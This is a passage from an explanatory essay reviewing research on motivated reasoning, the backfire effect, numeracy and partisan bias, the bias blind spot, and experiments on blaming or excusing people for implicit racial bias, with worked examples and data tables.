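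Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after students read the arguments, and found polarization. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, final attitudes were on average 27% more extreme than initial ones. The evidence was weaker for gun control, where several results would not have passed the usual test of statistical significance. Taber and Lodge also had no group that answered the questions twice without reading any arguments, so they couldn't rule out that thinking about the issue for an hour was enough to harden opinions. Still, they used partisan policy arguments, whereas Guess and Coppock used research findings, and people may react worse to an opponent's arguments than to data.

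The best-known claim that evidence makes matters worse is the backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in 2010, from experiments run in 2005 and 2006. Their participants read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and some of the articles also corrected it. Conservatives who read that investigators had found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq became more likely to think that Iraq had had such weapons before the invasion. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated this test with different wording a few months later, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a group, but a correction about tax cuts did.

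In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing divisive subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections produced it. Nyhan reassessed the idea in 2021 and concluded that journalists and other researchers had greatly exaggerated the importance of his finding. Corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Nyhan thinks false beliefs last because the benefit of a correction often fades, or because politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim.

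Someone who accepts a correction but repeats the old claim a month later may have forgotten the correction and heard the claim several more times, even if she seems to have been defending it all along. Evidence can also persuade people who are reputed to be impossible to persuade. In experiments where an AI responded to conspiracy believers' own arguments, many of them became less sure of their beliefs.

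### Two readers and one study

People rate evidence more highly when they like its conclusion, but their beliefs still shift towards evidence whose conclusion they dislike. These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a person with no motive to favour either conclusion could behave the same way.

Suppose two people disagree about a claim. The believer thinks it is 90% likely to be true and the sceptic 10%. Both hear about a study and think there is a 50% chance that it is reliable. A reliable study always gives the correct result. An unreliable one gives "true" half the time and "false" half the time, whatever the facts are. The study's result is "false".

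In 1,000 cases like this one, the study would be reliable in 500. The believer expects the claim to be false in 10% of those, which gives 50 "false" results. The study would be unreliable in the other 500 cases, and 250 of those would produce a "false" result by luck. Only 50 of the 300 "false" results, or about 17%, would then come from reliable studies. The claim would be true in 90% of the other 250 cases, which is 225 of the 300, so the believer's confidence should drop from 90% to 75%.

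The sceptic does the same sum but expects 450 of the 500 reliable studies to say "false".

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim before the study | 90% | 10% |
| Reliable studies that say "false", per 1,000 cases | 50 | 450 |
| Unreliable studies that say "false", per 1,000 cases | 250 | 250 |
| Probability that this study is reliable | 17% | 64% |
| Probability of the claim after the study | 75% | 4% |

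Neither the believer nor the sceptic wants the claim to be true or false, and the believer's confidence in it has fallen by 15 percentage points, while the sceptic's has moved by only six. But an onlooker who heard only their opinions of the study would probably accuse the believer of making excuses, because the believer first gave the study an even chance of being reliable and now thinks it probably worthless, solely because of its conclusion.

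Adding a second study of the same kind, this one finding that the claim is true, makes the example similar to the death-penalty experiment. The believer now gives this study a 60% chance of being reliable and the first about 7%, while the sceptic's ratings are the reverse. Like the Stanford students, each praises the study that agrees with them and dismisses the other. Both end up exactly where they started, at 90% and 10%, and most of the before-and-after studies also found that people did not become more extreme.

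Real people don't reason this neatly. The believer's original 90% might also come from years of wishful thinking, in which case a motive caused the belief even though each later step was sound. The example shows only that we can't infer a motive from low ratings of unwelcome evidence, because a strong prior belief produces them too.

Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s raised this objection to every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning, and that some theorists came to think the dispute was unresolvable. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, revived it against two common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe identical methods but switch the result, so that it pleases some readers and displeases others. In the other, they keep the information the same and switch the party that endorses it.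 Researchers who use either design to detect a motive must assume that the switch affects people's reasoning only through what they want to be true. Tappin and his co-authors argue that it often also changes other things, such as how plausible the result seems given what the reader already believes.

A party label also carries information about the source. When a politician says something awkward for their own side, listeners have some reason to believe it, because they would not expect the politician to invent it. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (2025) builds this kind of inference into a mathematical model of how people should respond to political sources. In two studies, the model predicted participants' changes of opinion fairly well without being fitted to the data. Participants also found a source more persuasive when its claims went against its own political leaning. Some of what looks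 like party loyalty may therefore be a reasonable judgement about who can be trusted on what.

Taber and Lodge had some sympathy for this defence. They allowed that a carefully considered attitude may deserve more trust than new information, especially when the information comes from political opponents. But they did not excuse people who distort everything they hear until it supports their views, since no fact could change their minds. Evidence could change the mind of the believer in the example, because a second and third study of the same kind against the claim, with none in its favour, would lower the believer's confidence to 50% and then 25%.

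### Numeracy and politics

Kahan (2017) and three co-authors looked for a motive in a different place. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, they asked whether people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then a table of results from an invented experiment. One version described a skin cream:

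| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The right method is to compare proportions. About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, against 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. Most people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works. The researchers gave other participants the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the answer. For the remaining participants, they relabelled the table to show whether crime fell or rose in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

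Overall, 59% of the participants got the answer wrong. On the skin-cream problem, the most numerate tenth got it right 75% of the time, regardless of their politics. On the gun-ban problem, only 57% of them did, and their success depended on whether the right answer fit their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it supported their politics than if it went against them. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

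Kahan argues that numerate people stopped at the obvious but wrong answer when they liked it, and did the calculation when they didn't. He also argues that this is rational for the individual, because one voter's opinion about guns has no effect on crime, but an unpopular opinion can lose that voter friends. On this view, people reason this way out of loyalty to a group, and better education would make the bias worse.

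Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect of numeracy. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a large preregistered replication and did not confirm it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results, including Persson's. Kahan and a co-author had blamed failures on small and unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro's team therefore used a panel representative of US adults, after confirming with one of the original authors that it would meet this objection. They tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as Kahan had, on gun control and four other divisive subjects.

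More numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original subject, the less numerate half did about 19 percentage points better when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. This difference between the halves could have been due to chance, but it went in the opposite direction from Kahan's.

Politics still had a smaller effect. Across all five subjects, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. Accounting for their prior beliefs about the policy reduced this only to about 8 points. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically charged numerical information*, had also found that people did better with welcome answers regardless of their numeracy. But Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically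 Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook surveyed opinion on a range of contested scientific topics and found very little partisan disagreement or evidence of motivated reasoning.

These results undercut one of the main pieces of evidence that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves. Taber and Lodge's findings still stand, but they concern political knowledge, and people who know a lot about politics usually have stronger opinions and more arguments ready. The pattern Kahan wanted to explain is also real. *Pro-Science Beliefs* (2025) recounts that the gap between opposing partisans on climate change, stem cell research and evolution is widest among the most reflective. Tappin and his colleagues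 have suggested that people who reason well rely more on what they already believe, which could produce this gap without any wish to protect an identity.

### Separating motive from prior belief

Statistical adjustment for prior belief can't settle the matter. Stagnaro's team asked people where they stood on a policy, but people reading a table about gun bans have many other expectations, such as how honestly cities report crime. If the adjustment misses some of these, the remaining 8 points will include their effects. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found a similar ambiguity when they gave Kahan's problems to 1,000 adults. When they sorted people by political identity, the most numerate were not the most partisan, but Kahan's pattern reappeared when they sorted the same people by their prior attitude to the issue. An attitude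 to gun control combines what a person wants with what that person expects, so the result doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

Yu and Opfer also showed some participants the same data on number lines instead of in a table. Accuracy was 75% higher with the number lines, and it rose whether the data supported people's politics, opposed them or had nothing to do with them. Many of the people who misread the tables evidently did so because they found the format hard, not because they wanted to.

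A better design removes the effect of prior belief. In the two-reader example, a person who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true would have no reason to doubt a study that called it false any more than one that called it true. If that person still trusted the welcome study more, prior belief about the claim couldn't explain it. The economist Michael Thaler used this idea in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked people to guess a politically sensitive figure, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether the message came from a truthful source or a false one. By their own estimate, the two possible messages were equally likely to be true. Yet they put more trust in messages that suited their party, on subjects that included crime, immigration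 and climate change. This is good evidence that political motives distort judgement.

Another solution is to create a motive that didn't exist before. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) asked people to estimate which of two states was true, using a signal they could interpret in more than one way. Participants had no financial reason to prefer either state under one payment scheme, but would earn more from one of the states under the other. Because the same people took part under both schemes, Qiao could compare each person's estimates with and without a financial reason to prefer one state.

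The effect of money on beliefs depended on how people reasoned. Most participants averaged across the possible interpretations of the signal, and the money barely changed their beliefs. A substantial minority picked the interpretation that seemed to fit the signal best and ignored the rest. They rated the more profitable state about 8 percentage points more likely than they did when they had no stake. This fits Kunda's account quite well, since people who pick a single interpretation can more easily pick a convenient one. However, people have less at stake in a laboratory payment than in a marriage or a political career, so stronger motives might affect more people.

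### How often "you are reasoning from motive" would be right

The table experiments allow a rough estimate of how often motivated reasoning causes one kind of mistake, though nobody has counted how many mistaken beliefs in daily life come from it. Suppose 60 out of 100 people misread a table whose message they dislike, which is close to the overall error rate in Kahan's experiment. By Stagnaro's figures, about nine of the 60, or 15%, would have read it correctly if the message had suited them. A friend who told all 60 that they were reasoning from motive would be wrong about the other 51, who would have made the same mistake with a table they liked.

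The estimate errs on the high side because it counts the entire gap as the effect of motive and none of it as the effect of prior belief. But it may be too low for people who have more to lose by reading a table correctly than survey respondents do, such as a man who has spent his savings on a clinic that sells the remedy. It also doesn't cover beliefs that people have built up over many years by choosing what to read, as Taber and Lodge's students did.

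The diagnosis is therefore sometimes right, but a person's hostility to evidence is a poor reason for making it, because a strong prior belief can also produce that hostility. One sign of a motive is that the belief changes when the person's interests change but the evidence doesn't, as when a manager decides that a rival company's product is safe in the week that the company hires him. Another is that people with the same information but nothing at stake reach a different conclusion, like the listener at the school music contest who wasn't Aksel's father.

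The friend of the man with the cold remedy has no such sign. If the man sells the remedy, or began to believe in it only after paying for a year's supply, a motive is more likely. Otherwise, it is at least as likely that he trusts the evidence of four colds because he has never seen how often colds go away on their own.

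## Studies of how people judge bias in themselves and in opponents

The friend may feel sure that bias explains the man's belief in the cold remedy, even without any sign of a motive. Psychologists who study the bias blind spot have measured how much more readily people see bias in others than in themselves, and how they then treat the people they consider biased.

### Why opponents seem biased

*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces this difference partly to naive realism, people's belief that they see an issue as it really is. People who believe this expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree. When someone doesn't, they look for the reason in that person. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) gives the example of someone who supports a welfare bill and whose colleague opposes it. The supporter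 first wonders whether the colleague lacks some information. If the colleague has heard the same facts, the supporter concludes that ideology or self-interest has warped the colleague's judgement.

People seldom conclude that they themselves are biased, because they look for bias in their own thoughts, where it rarely shows. A television viewer might wonder whether a guest seems persuasive only because he is a leader of the viewer's own religion. The viewer thinks it over, finds sound reasons for agreeing and feels reassured. But biases mostly work outside awareness, so the viewer would have found no bias even if there was one. Pronin calls this undue trust in looking inward the introspection illusion. When people judge others, they rely more on how those others act and on what they know about human nature.

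### Measuring the blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming circumstances for failure. The descriptions used the neutral words "effect" and "tendency". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). On average, they rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

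Stanford students might have good reason to think they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The students claimed no advantage over their classmates in procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, which are failings that people notice in themselves, at least afterwards.

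In a third survey, the researchers asked 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a longer list of biases. Six psychology students had separately judged how aware people become of each bias and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers thought they were less prone than other travellers to the unflattering biases and to the ones people don't notice, but equally prone to the rest. The two kinds overlapped so much that the researchers couldn't separate their effects. Biased assimilation, in which people interpret new evidence to suit what they already think, was both unflattering and hard to notice. It is closely related to confirmation bias, so the friend who mentions confirmation bias has probably picked one that people are slow to admit.

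Another study by Pronin and her co-authors comes closer to testing a general bias lesson. They had 91 students rate themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. On the next page, the students read that 70–80% of people do this, and then said how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79, or 24%, thought such measures would be less flattering. Another 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. The researchers had presented the bias as common, much as the advice recommends, and most of the students who seemed to show it exempted themselves. *I AM Being Fair* (Frantz, 2006) reports a related experiment in which people failed to correct for a bias even after it was explained to them.

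If the 91 students were typical of Stanford, however, about 45 of them could have been above the middle of the group. Of the 60 who admitted no bias, at least 15 or so must have been mistaken, but as many as 45 could have been correct. A persuader who met one of the 60 couldn't tell whether that student was mistaken. The study also had no group that skipped the description, so it can't show whether reading about the bias made anyone more willing to admit it.

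The researchers also tested whether people who had just shown a bias would notice it in a partner. Pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did. The researchers then described the self-serving tendency and asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. In those 15 pairs, students on average gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Nearly all of this difference came from the high scorers, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. The low scorers gave their partners 3.60 and themselves 3.40. Apparently people find it easier to see bias in someone who dismisses a test than in someone who praises it.

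### Intelligence and later replications

Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied in 2012 whether cognitive ability protects people from the bias blind spot. According to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), they found a blind spot for every classic cognitive bias they used, such as judging a decision by how it turned out. People with higher scores on the SAT, a US university entrance test, had larger blind spots, as did people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking and on two questionnaires about enjoying thought and being open-minded.

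When West and his co-authors tested people for the biases themselves, the results were generally unrelated to ability or to the size of the blind spot, so greater ability did not generally justify a claim to be less biased. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), who asked mostly about social biases, found no link between the blind spot and verbal SAT scores, while higher mathematics scores were weakly linked to a smaller blind spot. Both teams relied on scores that participants reported from memory. Intelligence therefore seems to offer little protection, but the evidence that it makes the blind spot worse is mixed.

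The blind spot itself has replicated well. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) reproduced the original effects in preregistered experiments, whose plans they had recorded in advance. Mandel's team found the blind spot again in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the first, participants rated their own bias at 4.20 out of 7 and the average respondent's at 4.73, an effect size of 0.45.

Mandel and colleagues doubt, though, that the whole gap reflects poor self-knowledge. Researchers typically tell participants that people in general show a certain bias, then ask how much the average person shows it and how much they do themselves. Participants who believe the researchers will say that the average person is biased, but they haven't been told whether they themselves are. The ratings fit this explanation. About 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, while 50% rated themselves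 above it, and the self-ratings varied more. The explanation works less well for the pairs of students, who read only that "some people" are self-serving and judged a particular partner.

If Mandel's team is right, a general lesson about bias could fail even when the listener isn't defensive. A man who believes a remedy cures his colds might fully agree that people tend to see causes where there are none, yet not apply this to his own colds because nobody has asked him to.

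The ratings also don't show who is mistaken. Pronin notes that the gap sometimes arises because people deny their own biases and sometimes because they exaggerate other people's. In one experiment in her review, an offer of payment didn't change students' plans to give blood, but they assumed it would affect their peers. A friend who attributes someone's belief to bias could also be exaggerating that person's bias.

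### From disagreement to conflict

People judge others as more biased the more they disagree with them. Ditto and his co-authors (2018, *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*) asked visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Supporters of each party thought the other side was substantially more biased. *Are You a Naive Realist*, in Nautilus, describes a study by Lee Ross in which participants filled in questionnaires about their views and then read one filled in by a peer. Their judgement of how rational or biased the peer was depended entirely on how similar they believed the peer's views were to their own.

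In *When disagreement gets ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) studied what people do once they think an opponent is biased. They propose a spiral in which people see bias in those who disagree with them, become combative as a result, and then look biased to their opponents. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes how they tested each step.

| Step in the spiral | What the researchers compared | Result |
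|---|---|---|
| Disagreement leads people to see bias | People who agreed or disagreed, to varying degrees, with a university president's position on affirmative action | The more people disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Making her position more extreme had no significant effect. |
| Seeing bias makes people combative | An opposing senator whose psychological profile described a person prone to bias, and one whose profile described a relatively objective person | People were readier to attack the biased senator's credibility and less ready to listen. |
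| Combative people look biased | An opponent who used competitive tactics, and one who used cooperative tactics | People thought the competitive opponent was more biased, had less hope of a peaceful solution and were more inclined to be aggressive in return. |

The senator experiment matters most for the advice because the researchers themselves varied how biased the opponent seemed. Nearly everyone still preferred cooperation, but the preference was weaker when the senator seemed prone to bias. Psychology in Action gives a plausible reason, that calm argument seems like a waste of time with someone who can't weigh it. Strawson's objective attitude, in which people manage others instead of reasoning with them, would lead to similar behaviour.

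However, the study compared the biased senator with an objective one, so it shows only that people treat an opponent worse if they think the opponent is biased than if they think the opponent is fair-minded. To test whether a bias explanation is worse than a moral one, the researchers would have needed a third senator who understood the issue and opposed the participant out of greed or spite. People might have fought that senator hardest.

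Pronin reports earlier experiments in which participants led to see suicide terrorists as biased decision-makers favoured bombs and ground strikes, while those led to see them as objective favoured negotiation. These experiments have the same limitation, because no participants read about terrorists who were both clear-headed and cruel.

The senator's profile also differed from the explanation that advisers recommend, which describes a bias that everyone shares. It described him as relatively prone to bias, which suggests that he was worse than other people. Participants only said how they would deal with him. They never explained his bias to him, and he had no chance to change his mind. The experiment therefore bears mainly on explanations that people keep to themselves. People who hope that thinking of bias instead of malice will make them kinder should probably also remind themselves that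 they are biased too.

### Perceived objectivity and hostility in an election

Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020), in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, followed supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton through the 2016 presidential debates. On the day of the first debate, 870 people rated how much certain influences had shaped the views of each candidate's supporters. Three were respectable, such as knowledge of facts and history, and four were not, including propaganda and self-interest. The researchers subtracted the average rating for the less respectable influences from the average for the respectable ones, so a positive score meant people thought a candidate's supporters had mostly good reasons for their views.

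Partisans rated their own side +1.24 and the other side −3.00, a very large difference (effect size 1.38). Undecided voters rated Trump's supporters −1.93 and Clinton's −1.52. Compared with undecided voters, partisans were about 1.3 points harsher on their opponents but about three points kinder to their own side. Undecided voters are not a perfect standard of fairness, but the comparison suggests that partisans go wrong more by thinking too well of their allies than by thinking too badly of their opponents.

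Over the next 24 days, people who saw a large difference between the two camps had about a 1% chance of switching candidates or becoming undecided, compared with 15% for those who saw a small difference. When the researchers offered a book as a lottery prize, about 16% of the first group chose one that favoured the opposing candidate, compared with 40% of the second. Seeing a larger difference still predicted hardening support after the researchers controlled for how strongly people had backed their candidate at the start.

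Two days before the election, the researchers asked another 1,715 people about the author of a political blog post and about how evil each candidate's supporters were. About 13% of Clinton supporters and 17% of Trump supporters called the other side's average supporter very or extremely evil. People who saw more bias also tended to see more evil, though the correlation was weak (0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If people used "biased" as a charitable alternative to "evil", those who saw more bias should have seen less evil.

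Schwalbe and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes. Seeing opponents as biased may harden people's views, but something else, such as strong dislike, could cause both. Participants' ratings of the two camps' objectivity and personal traits were so closely related that both may largely reflect how much participants liked each side. The link with "evil" also disappeared once the researchers accounted for how participants had rated the blogger's character. The study is good evidence that people can see an opponent as both biased and wicked, but it does little to show that one belief causes the other.

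### Stupid or evil

The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, tested this in four studies with 1,660 Americans. Participants rated both political sides on 12 negative descriptions, six about intelligence, such as "illogical" and "don't appreciate facts", and six about morality, such as "have bad intentions". The table gives the average ratings of opponents on a scale from 1 to 7.

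| Participants | Opponents' lack of intelligence | Opponents' immorality |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 4.44 | 3.67 |
| North Carolina residents, judging how the other side had voted | 4.18 | 3.19 |
| Representative sample of Democrats and Republicans | 4.35 | 3.98 |
| Smaller sample of Democrats and Republicans | 4.87 | 4.18 |

Krauthammer was half right, since both sides rated their opponents as more stupid than evil. The gap was smallest in the representative sample. Question wording may matter too, because a Pew survey that asked people to compare the other party's members with the average American had found the reverse. 55% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats called them more immoral, but fewer than 40% of either party called them more unintelligent.

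In the fourth study, participants also guessed how each party sees the other. Democrats correctly expected Republicans to see them as more unintelligent than immoral. Republicans expected Democrats to rate them equally badly on intelligence and morality. Participants overestimated how harsh the ratings were.

These results make it likely that people will sometimes hear a cognitive explanation as an insult. The descriptions of low intelligence included "irrational", "not thinking clearly" and "can't be reasoned with", and a person may hear something similar in "that's just your confirmation bias". Someone who already expects political opponents to consider them stupid could easily take the remark as confirmation. The risk seems smaller for the man with the cold remedy, who has no reason to see his friend as an opponent.

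Partisans already tend to blame their opponents' thinking rather than their characters, and they still dislike one another. These results also complicate the advice that people should do this to get on better. Partisans seem not to admit that their own side thinks badly too, and because of the bias blind spot, that is the hardest part of the advice to follow sincerely.

But Hartman and colleagues measured how people rate their opponents, not how it feels to be judged that way. Some people may find "you're biased" easier to take than "you're wicked", while others would rather have their morals questioned than their intelligence. An insult might also fail to offend, or offend someone who later checks the facts and changes their mind. To find out whether a bias explanation persuades, researchers would have to randomly assign some listeners to hear one and others to hear a moral condemnation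 or a plain correction, then compare their beliefs.

### How threatened opponents feel

People may also exaggerate how defensive their opponents are. In *You can't handle the truth!*, Dorison and Minson (2022) report four preregistered studies of disagreements over deeply held views, with 1,707 participants. They measured self-threat, the feeling that something endangers one's sense of who one is. Participants consistently thought their opponents felt more threatened than the opponents reported.

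Dorison and Minson found that naive realism helped to account for the error. A person who thinks the truth is obvious needs to explain why an opponent won't accept it, and a convenient explanation is that the opponent can't bear to. The overestimate also raised people's confidence in persuasion. That confidence may be misplaced if the opponent finds the arguments weak rather than hard to bear.

The studies show only that opponents report feeling less threat than others expect. They may feel more than they report, since people who miss their own biases may also miss their own defensiveness, or prefer not to admit it. Still, the friend has no better access to the man's feelings than the man does. If the friend wrongly assumes that the man feels threatened, he may spend the conversation soothing him and never raise the trials, which the man might have been willing to discuss.

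## Experiments that blame people or excuse them

Scaife and colleagues wanted to know whether the excusing tone of company bias training helps. No earlier researchers had blamed some participants for an implicit bias, excused others and compared the results.

### Blame and excuse after a test of racial bias

The researchers measured bias with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words on a computer as fast as they can. A positive score means they sort faster when white faces share a key with good words than when Black faces do, and zero means no preference. In the first experiment, 83 students at the University of Sheffield took the test without hearing anything about their own bias and averaged 0.48.

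In the second experiment, 116 students began with a simulation in which they had less than a second to decide whether to shoot each man they saw. Some men were Black and some white, and each held a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. The experimenter pretended to analyse the results, told every student that they were biased, and either blamed or excused them for it. Some students interrupted to explain or deny the bias, but the experimenter asked them to wait until the end. All the students then took the association test.

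The blamed students averaged 0.18 and the excused students 0.24. The gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. A further test ruled out a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more in either direction.

Of the 56 students who heard that they were blameless, 49 still reported feeling guilty and 23 felt blamed. The script may be the reason, because students heard that they shouldn't feel guilty, but also that one would hope, morally speaking, that people don't have such attitudes, and that people who do tend to discriminate. Scaife and colleagues accept that the experiment may therefore not show what happens when people feel no blame, but it does show what happens when a speaker tries to remove it. A charge as serious as racism may hurt however kindly the speaker puts it. The man with the cold remedy has much less to feel guilty about, so he might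 accept an excuse more easily, or not need one.

Both groups scored far below the 0.48 of the first experiment. Both messages may have reduced bias, but practice on the shooting task, which the students in the first experiment had not done, might also have affected the scores. In a third experiment, all 162 students did the task. The researchers blamed half of them and told the other half only that their data had come through. The two halves' bias scores differed little, and the margin of error ran from blame increasing bias by 0.14 standard deviations to blame reducing it by 0.49. Blame probably didn't make implicit bias much worse, and may have had no effect on it.

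| Students | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: heard nothing about their own bias | 0.48 |
| Experiment 2: blamed | 0.18 |
| Experiment 2: excused | 0.24 |
| Experiment 2: both groups, six months later | 0.42 |
| Experiment 3: blamed | 0.29 |
| Experiment 3: heard nothing about their own bias | 0.39 |

Sixty students from the second experiment came back after six months, 36 of them from the blamed group. Their scores had risen almost to the level of the first experiment. They remembered feeling guilty (5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7) and upset (4.4), yet over 90% were glad they had taken part. About two-thirds said the experience had made them less likely to make prejudiced judgements, and the same proportion said they had since done something to treat people equally.

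These answers sound encouraging, but we can't learn much from them about blame in particular, because the published figures combine both groups. The researchers also point out that students who regretted the experience were probably less likely to return. Everyone in the follow-up had received a message, so some of these students might have made the same efforts without one.

### Blame or bad news

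In the third experiment, blame had a large effect on students' intentions to change their behaviour. This is the best evidence that blame helps, and Scaife and colleagues consider it strong.

However, the question was whether students intended to change because of the experiment. The blamed students had just learned that they were biased against Black people. The others had learned that their results would mean nothing until all the data were in, so they had no fault to correct. Students told of their bias in a neutral tone might have formed the same intentions as the blamed ones.

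Suppose that learning about a bias raises students' average intention from 3.5 to 4.9, and that blame adds 0.1. Or suppose that learning about it raises the average to 5.5, and that blame makes students resentful and lowers it to 5.0. Blame helps slightly in the first case and does harm in the second, but an experiment that compares only blamed students with students who hear nothing about the bias would find averages of 5.0 and 3.5 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need a third group that hears about the bias without blame.

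The second experiment was meant to have such a group, but the comparison of intentions to change comes from the third. So Scaife and colleagues go further than their experiments allow when they write that excusing messages seemed less effective than blame at promoting those intentions. They also report that students who felt more blamed or more guilty had somewhat stronger intentions to change (correlations of 0.22 and 0.17). But they calculated these figures across both groups, so the correlations may only reflect the difference between students who had received bad news and students who hadn't.

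The students might also have promised to change just to end an awkward situation. The blamed group was more anxious than the other (d = 0.41), and a member of staff had just told them that racial bias was morally unacceptable. The researchers reply that the excused students in the second experiment had an easy way to escape their discomfort, yet most still felt guilty. This reply is weak, because people can't stop feeling guilty just by being told to. The researchers also reply, more convincingly, that many students in the follow-up said they had acted on their intentions, though this was self-reported. Scaife and colleagues add that even a promise made under social pressure could be useful if it leads people to behave better.

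The students were also an unusually receptive audience. Nearly all of them said that judging people by race was morally unacceptable. The blaming script relied on this agreement and included a statement that the students probably knew such bias was wrong. Students in the second experiment rated Black job candidates so generously that the researchers suspected them of trying to prove they weren't racist. The experimenter also spoke calmly and had some authority.

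Scaife and colleagues warn that blame might work differently if the speaker were angrier, or if the listener rejected the norm, in which case it might even increase bias. The man with the cold remedy is in a somewhat similar position. He may agree that people should check their beliefs against evidence, but he thinks he has done so, four times. If his friend calls the belief irresponsible, the man is likely to dispute the charge rather than resolve to do better.

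### Saying first that the bias is common

Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021), in *Reducing defensive responding to implicit bias feedback*, tested something closer to the usual advice. In four experiments, about 2,500 white Americans took the association test online. The researchers then gave most of them made-up results indicating a bias in favour of white people.

Before seeing the result, which attributed bias to them personally, some participants read a short, reassuring message about bias in general. It said that unconscious racial bias is extremely common, that even social scientists who study discrimination have it, and that people who become aware of it can control it. In the first two experiments, it also said that such bias doesn't come from deep-rooted bigotry.

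Participants then rated how credible, objective, valid and useful the test was. The researchers treated low ratings as defensiveness. In the table, higher numbers on the scale from 1 to 7 mean more defensiveness.

| Experiment | No result | Result only | Message, then result | Effect size of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.03 | 4.74 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 3.82 | 5.18 | 4.29 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 5.37 | 5.01 | 0.24 |
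| 4 | 4.60 | 5.31 | 4.88 | 0.31 |

The message reduced defensiveness in all four experiments, with a combined effect size of 0.27. In the three that included people who received no result, it removed 30% to 65% of the defensiveness that the result had caused. Across all four, people who read the message also admitted to slightly more bias, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale.

The wording of the result itself seems to have mattered less. The first two experiments exaggerated the bias, while the last two reported only a "moderate automatic preference" for white people. People who hadn't read the message were about as defensive with either wording. Since the researchers did not randomly assign people to the harsher or milder wording, this is only weak evidence.

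It is also unclear which part of the message helped. In the third experiment, telling people only that the bias was common worked about as well as the full message, and so did telling them only that they could control it. In the fourth, neither part alone had a detectable effect. The groups were too small to settle the question, and Vitriol and Moskowitz recommend only the full message.

Their measure of defensiveness has a more serious weakness. The results were false, so a participant who thought "that can't be right" had a point, but the researchers would have counted this as defensiveness. The message also gave people grounds for trusting the test. The first version said that researchers had used the test on very many people in countless studies, and later versions appealed to agreement among scientists. Some participants may have trusted the test more because it sounded well established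 rather than because they felt less accused.

*Less Biased yet More Defensive* (Vitriol, O’Shea and Calanchini, 2023) gives another reason for caution. The study covered 8,000 white visitors to a public website who had taken the test and received real results showing a bias. A statistical model separated their automatic associations from their ability to control them. The more defensive visitors had less control, but their associations also tended to be less biased. An experiment with 547 people again linked defensiveness to less control, but not to less biased associations. If the second link is real, some people may object to the diagnosis because it fits them less well than it fits others.

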